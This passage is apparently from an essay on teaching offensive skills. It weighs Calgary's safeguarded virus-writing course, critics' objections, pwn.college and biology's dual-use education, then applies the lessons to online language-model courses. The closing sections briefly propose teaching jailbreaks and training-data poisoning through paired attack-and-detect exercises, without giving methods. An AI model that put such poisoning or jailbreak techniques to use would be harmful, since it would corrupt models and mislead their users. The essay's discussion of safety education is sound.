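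Two linked groups of antivirus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, condemned the course. In a joint statement reported in eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy*, they argued that students could dissect the many viruses already on the internet, or write harmless programs that showed how an infection gets in. More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. The antivirus companies Sophos and Trend Micro told Datamation they wouldn't hire anyone who had taken it.

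The critics also doubted that any laboratory could keep the skill from being used outside it. In ITBusiness.ca's *Computer science class has students make malware*, AVIEN's spokesman, Robert Vibert, said that a student could go home and write a slightly different virus without copying anything from the lab. The security author Rob Slade thought the skill was useless for defence, because students who concentrated on a few attacks would overlook thousands of others. The university replied that nobody with bad intentions would spend $40,000 and wait years for a place on the course.

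Aycock took the worry about containment seriously. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004), which he wrote with his head of department, describes legal, ethical, social, behavioural and technical safeguards. They wanted all five because securing the laboratory could not stop a student from working on a virus somewhere else. Students could enter the laboratory only after studying law, which took up the first tenth of the course, and ethics, which took up roughly the next tenth. They also had to sign an agreement drawn up by the university's lawyers, and anyone who refused could switch to another course.

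The laboratory was a brick-walled room with two cameras and no network connection to the outside. Nobody could carry a phone or a disk past a strip of bright tape on the floor. Students worked in pairs on machines that required both of them to log in, so misusing one would have taken two people. Every virus had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the lab or after December 2003. Aycock and Barker based the rules on those for biohazard laboratories and had outsiders review them. They had planned to let students bring disks in, but dropped the idea when reviewers objected. Aycock followed the rules himself, leaving his phone at the tape in front of the students.

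Only fourth-year computer science students could enrol, and IT World Canada reported that the university expected 16. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* gives fuller entry conditions for a sister course that began in 2005. Undergraduates needed a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4, and a committee judged their essays on why they wanted to take the course. The course had 16 places, and the instructor checked the identity of everyone at the lectures. Law and ethics took 19% of the lecture time, or about six hours, and students also did a written ethics assignment.

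The programming assignments came in pairs. Students first wrote spyware that captured a password for a fictitious bank. They then exchanged programs and wrote software that detected and removed everyone's spyware. Another pair did the same for spam and spam filters.

### What happened afterwards

The Calgary courses did no reported harm. In 2006 Aycock told a reporter that he knew of no student who had misused the material (Gaudiano, 2006, *Controversial course teaches spyware writing*). One graduate, who was then working at a research agency of the Canadian defence department, said that writing malware had helped him judge whether the defences he proposed would work. Two years later, *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (Ford and Allen, 2008) also reported no immediate damage from Aycock's classes. Ford and Allen are more credible witnesses than Aycock because they taught a rival course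 at the Florida Institute of Technology and opposed having students write viruses.

EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* describes a warmer industry response to the 2005 course. The head of one filtering company said he would rather hire engineers who already knew how spam worked, but McAfee and Sophos representatives still vowed not to hire Aycock's students. The University of Calgary offered the virus course as late as 2019, and students still needed the department's consent to take it.

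Calgary's clean record is reassuring but weak evidence. If one student in 50 were inclined to misuse the skill, a class of 16 would include no such student almost three times out of four. A teacher might also never hear about a former student's crimes. And because Calgary used all its safeguards at once on carefully chosen students, we can't tell from the record which safeguards mattered, or whether any did. Aycock and Barker say they would still like to measure the effect of the nontechnical ones.

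### Ledin's case for teaching malware

George Ledin, a computer scientist at Sonoma State University in California, argued that leaving malware out of courses was more dangerous than teaching it. In January 2005 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that computer science students should study viruses in circulation and program their own, since reading a book was no substitute for practice. He thought three things stood in the way: the subject appeared dangerous, teachers feared blame for what students did, and most professors were ignorant of the subject. He answered the worry about danger by saying that biology students handle microorganisms under supervision. He thought people should compare ordinary malware to influenza or measles, which many laboratories study, and not to nuclear weapons. He also wanted the teaching to include a strong ethical component.

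Ledin taught such a course in spring 2007. In *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier reported approvingly that no new malware escaped and no student wrote a virus for a class project. But if nobody wrote a virus, the course didn't test the controversial part of Ledin's proposal.

In 2011 he complained again, in Communications of the ACM, that universities still weren't teaching malware and that malware had become a much worse problem. That doesn't show that more teaching would have helped, since malware might have spread just as fast with better-trained graduates. It is easier to accept his more modest claim that every computer science student should learn a little about malware, as they do about databases, without becoming a specialist. Even some of his opponents agreed that professionals knew too little about security, though they disputed his method.

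Ford and Allen's course is the best argument against his method. Their students signed a statement forbidding them to write malware, and learned from simulations and harmless programs. For example, a student could intercept a computer's own system calls to see how a virus hides, without building one. Exam results were good and nobody reported an incident. Ford and Allen accept that writing live malware probably excites students and so helps them learn, but think the risks outweigh that benefit. They knew of no study that had tried to measure how well any kind of malware teaching worked.

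### Offensive security is now an ordinary subject

Universities have since gone much further than Calgary did. Arizona State University's pwn.college teaches people to break into deliberately vulnerable programs. It began in 2018 as an advanced elective, and in 2020 the university opened it online to anyone for free. *Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge by November 2025. Only about a tenth of them were the university's own students.

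Since 2022 Arizona State has also required all its computer science undergraduates to take an introductory course in this style, which enrols 600 to 1,000 students a term. More than a dozen universities now use the pwn.college platform, according to Arizona State University's *Enlightening cybersecurity*. The platform has funding from the US Department of Defense. A US government catalogue also lists another university's fully online course on the same subject (CISA, *IT 6843 Ethical Hacking*).

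pwn.college admits public learners without an application essay or identity check. Nelson and colleagues mention spam, bad behaviour in the chat channels and students looking up old solutions as drawbacks of this openness, but they don't discuss misuse of the skills taught. The teachers clearly don't regard misuse as a pressing problem, but they haven't published a count of learners who went on to commit crimes. The platform's growth is therefore better evidence that attitudes have changed than that the risk was small.

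### Biology added warnings to skills it already taught

Biology students learn to alter DNA as a normal part of their training. Dual-use education teaches them how someone could use such work to cause harm, and what scientists should do about it. Much of the pressure for this teaching came from people concerned with biological weapons. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* (2008) reported a survey of how much of it European universities offered. The project that ran the survey included a disarmament research centre. The US National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) drew on an international workshop held in Warsaw in 2009.

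The countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention encouraged training programmes and voluntary codes of conduct at their eighth review conference (*The vital importance of a web of prevention*, 2021). This seems to have achieved little. IDSA (2024) found that efforts had been fragmented and that awareness among life scientists remained low. Ibbotson and Shang surveyed 199 university courses related to agribusiness and found clear biosecurity content in only 4%, none of which covered biological weapons (*The urgent need for biosecurity education within the agribusiness sector*, 2026).

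Scientists' awareness of misuse depends a good deal on what they work with. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), which describes discussions among Swiss scientists, reports that those who worked with dangerous pathogens already talked about misuse regularly. Others thought awareness in their own fields was low. Graduate students said their degrees hadn't covered misuse, even when they had covered laboratory safety and scientific integrity.

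In early 2022, Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed researchers who manipulate DNA or RNA at a leading American university, and analysed 127 responses (*Unmet Expectations*, 2025). About 70% had received training on laboratory accidents, 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on publishing information that others could misuse. They also asked how often a typical scientist should consider each risk and how often the respondent really did. Among the 24 students, postdocs and staff who answered about deliberate misuse, the most common answer was that they never considered it, and one person considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

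The sample is small, comes from one university, and consists mostly of people who worked with fairly low-risk organisms. Someone who studies harmless bacteria may have good reason not to think about bioweapons every month. But Greene and colleagues compared each respondent with that person's own standards, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

These surveys suggest that nearly two decades of recommendations haven't made dual-use education normal, and *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) still recommends that universities make it compulsory. The surveys can't show whether such education raised awareness, because they covered different people in different fields and none tested the same scientists before and after a course.

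Universities often require training on laboratory accidents, which probably explains most of the gap between 70% and 13%. Similarly, if professional bodies only encourage safety material in courses on building language models, a few enthusiasts would probably add it and most courses would stay as they are. A requirement would reach more learners, though it wouldn't guarantee new habits. Even for accidents, only 4 of 19 non-faculty respondents considered the risk as often as they thought scientists should.

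### Which safeguards would work online?

Most of Calgary's safeguards controlled the students, which is very hard to do when anyone can watch the lectures. A university can still choose who gets a graded place, feedback or free computing time in a course on building language models, but this doesn't stop others from learning the skill on their own, and neither does ARENA's selection of participants.

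Restricting materials works only before publication. Calgary's staff shredded students' printouts, but teachers can't recall a video that thousands of people have downloaded. They can still leave out the most dangerous details. The teachers of pwn.college, an open course, removed or trimmed recordings that gave away too much of a solution, although they did so to make students think for themselves.

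An online course can partly reproduce a supervised laboratory. Pwn.college's learners, for example, work in a browser on machines that the course provides. A course on building language models could do the same for an exercise on a capable model, letting learners test it without getting a copy of its weights.

Codes of conduct are easy to put online but probably do little there. A Calgary student who broke the agreement faced a failing grade and possible legal action, whereas someone who ticks a box on a website under a false name risks almost nothing. Even sincere agreement may not help much. In the survey by Greene and colleagues, 82% of those asked about deliberate misuse felt at least slightly responsible for thinking about the risk of it, but hardly any of the junior researchers thought about it as often as they believed they should.

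Required ethics content would only partly carry over to an online course. A website that marks exercises automatically could lock the later ones until learners finished a safety unit, much as Calgary kept students out of the laboratory, but anyone who downloaded the code could skip the lock. Calgary's paired assignments would carry over better because the defence is part of the exercise. In a building course, one learner could plant bad examples in a training set and another could try to find them. Outside review would also work, since a safety researcher can read an exercise before the teacher posts it.

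### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a student's first chatbot, a computer virus can escape, spread and do damage even if its author meant no harm. The chatbot therefore doesn't call for physical precautions such as cameras and tape on the floor. In this respect, a course on building language models already resembles what AVIEN and AVIEWS asked for in 2003, which was teaching with a harmless program that shows how dangerous ones work.

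Biology is a closer match to building language models, because the same techniques apply to harmless and dangerous organisms, and laboratories take stricter precautions with the dangerous ones. Teachers could likewise base their precautions on what a model can do, taking none with a tiny model trained on Shakespeare and some in an exercise on a capable one. But a biologist who wants to misuse a technique also has to obtain the pathogen, while anyone can download the weights of a capable open model, and precautions inside the course can't prevent that.

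The case for teaching attacks is also uncertain. Security teachers still disagree about whether defenders need to have written malware, and whether people in AI safety need to have practiced attacks probably depends on their job. A red-teamer has to attack models, but someone who drafts regulations or works on supervising advanced systems may only need to understand how attacks work.

Writing a language model is closer to writing an operating system, which teaches students what a virus exploits, than to writing a virus. Ledin's argument therefore supports adding jailbreaks and data poisoning to a model-building course more than it supports the rest of the course. Ford and Allen's experience suggests that harmless versions of these attacks can teach much of the same material. They found it harder to make such exercises engaging than to cover the material, but this may be less of a problem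 when students are trying to break a chatbot they trained themselves.
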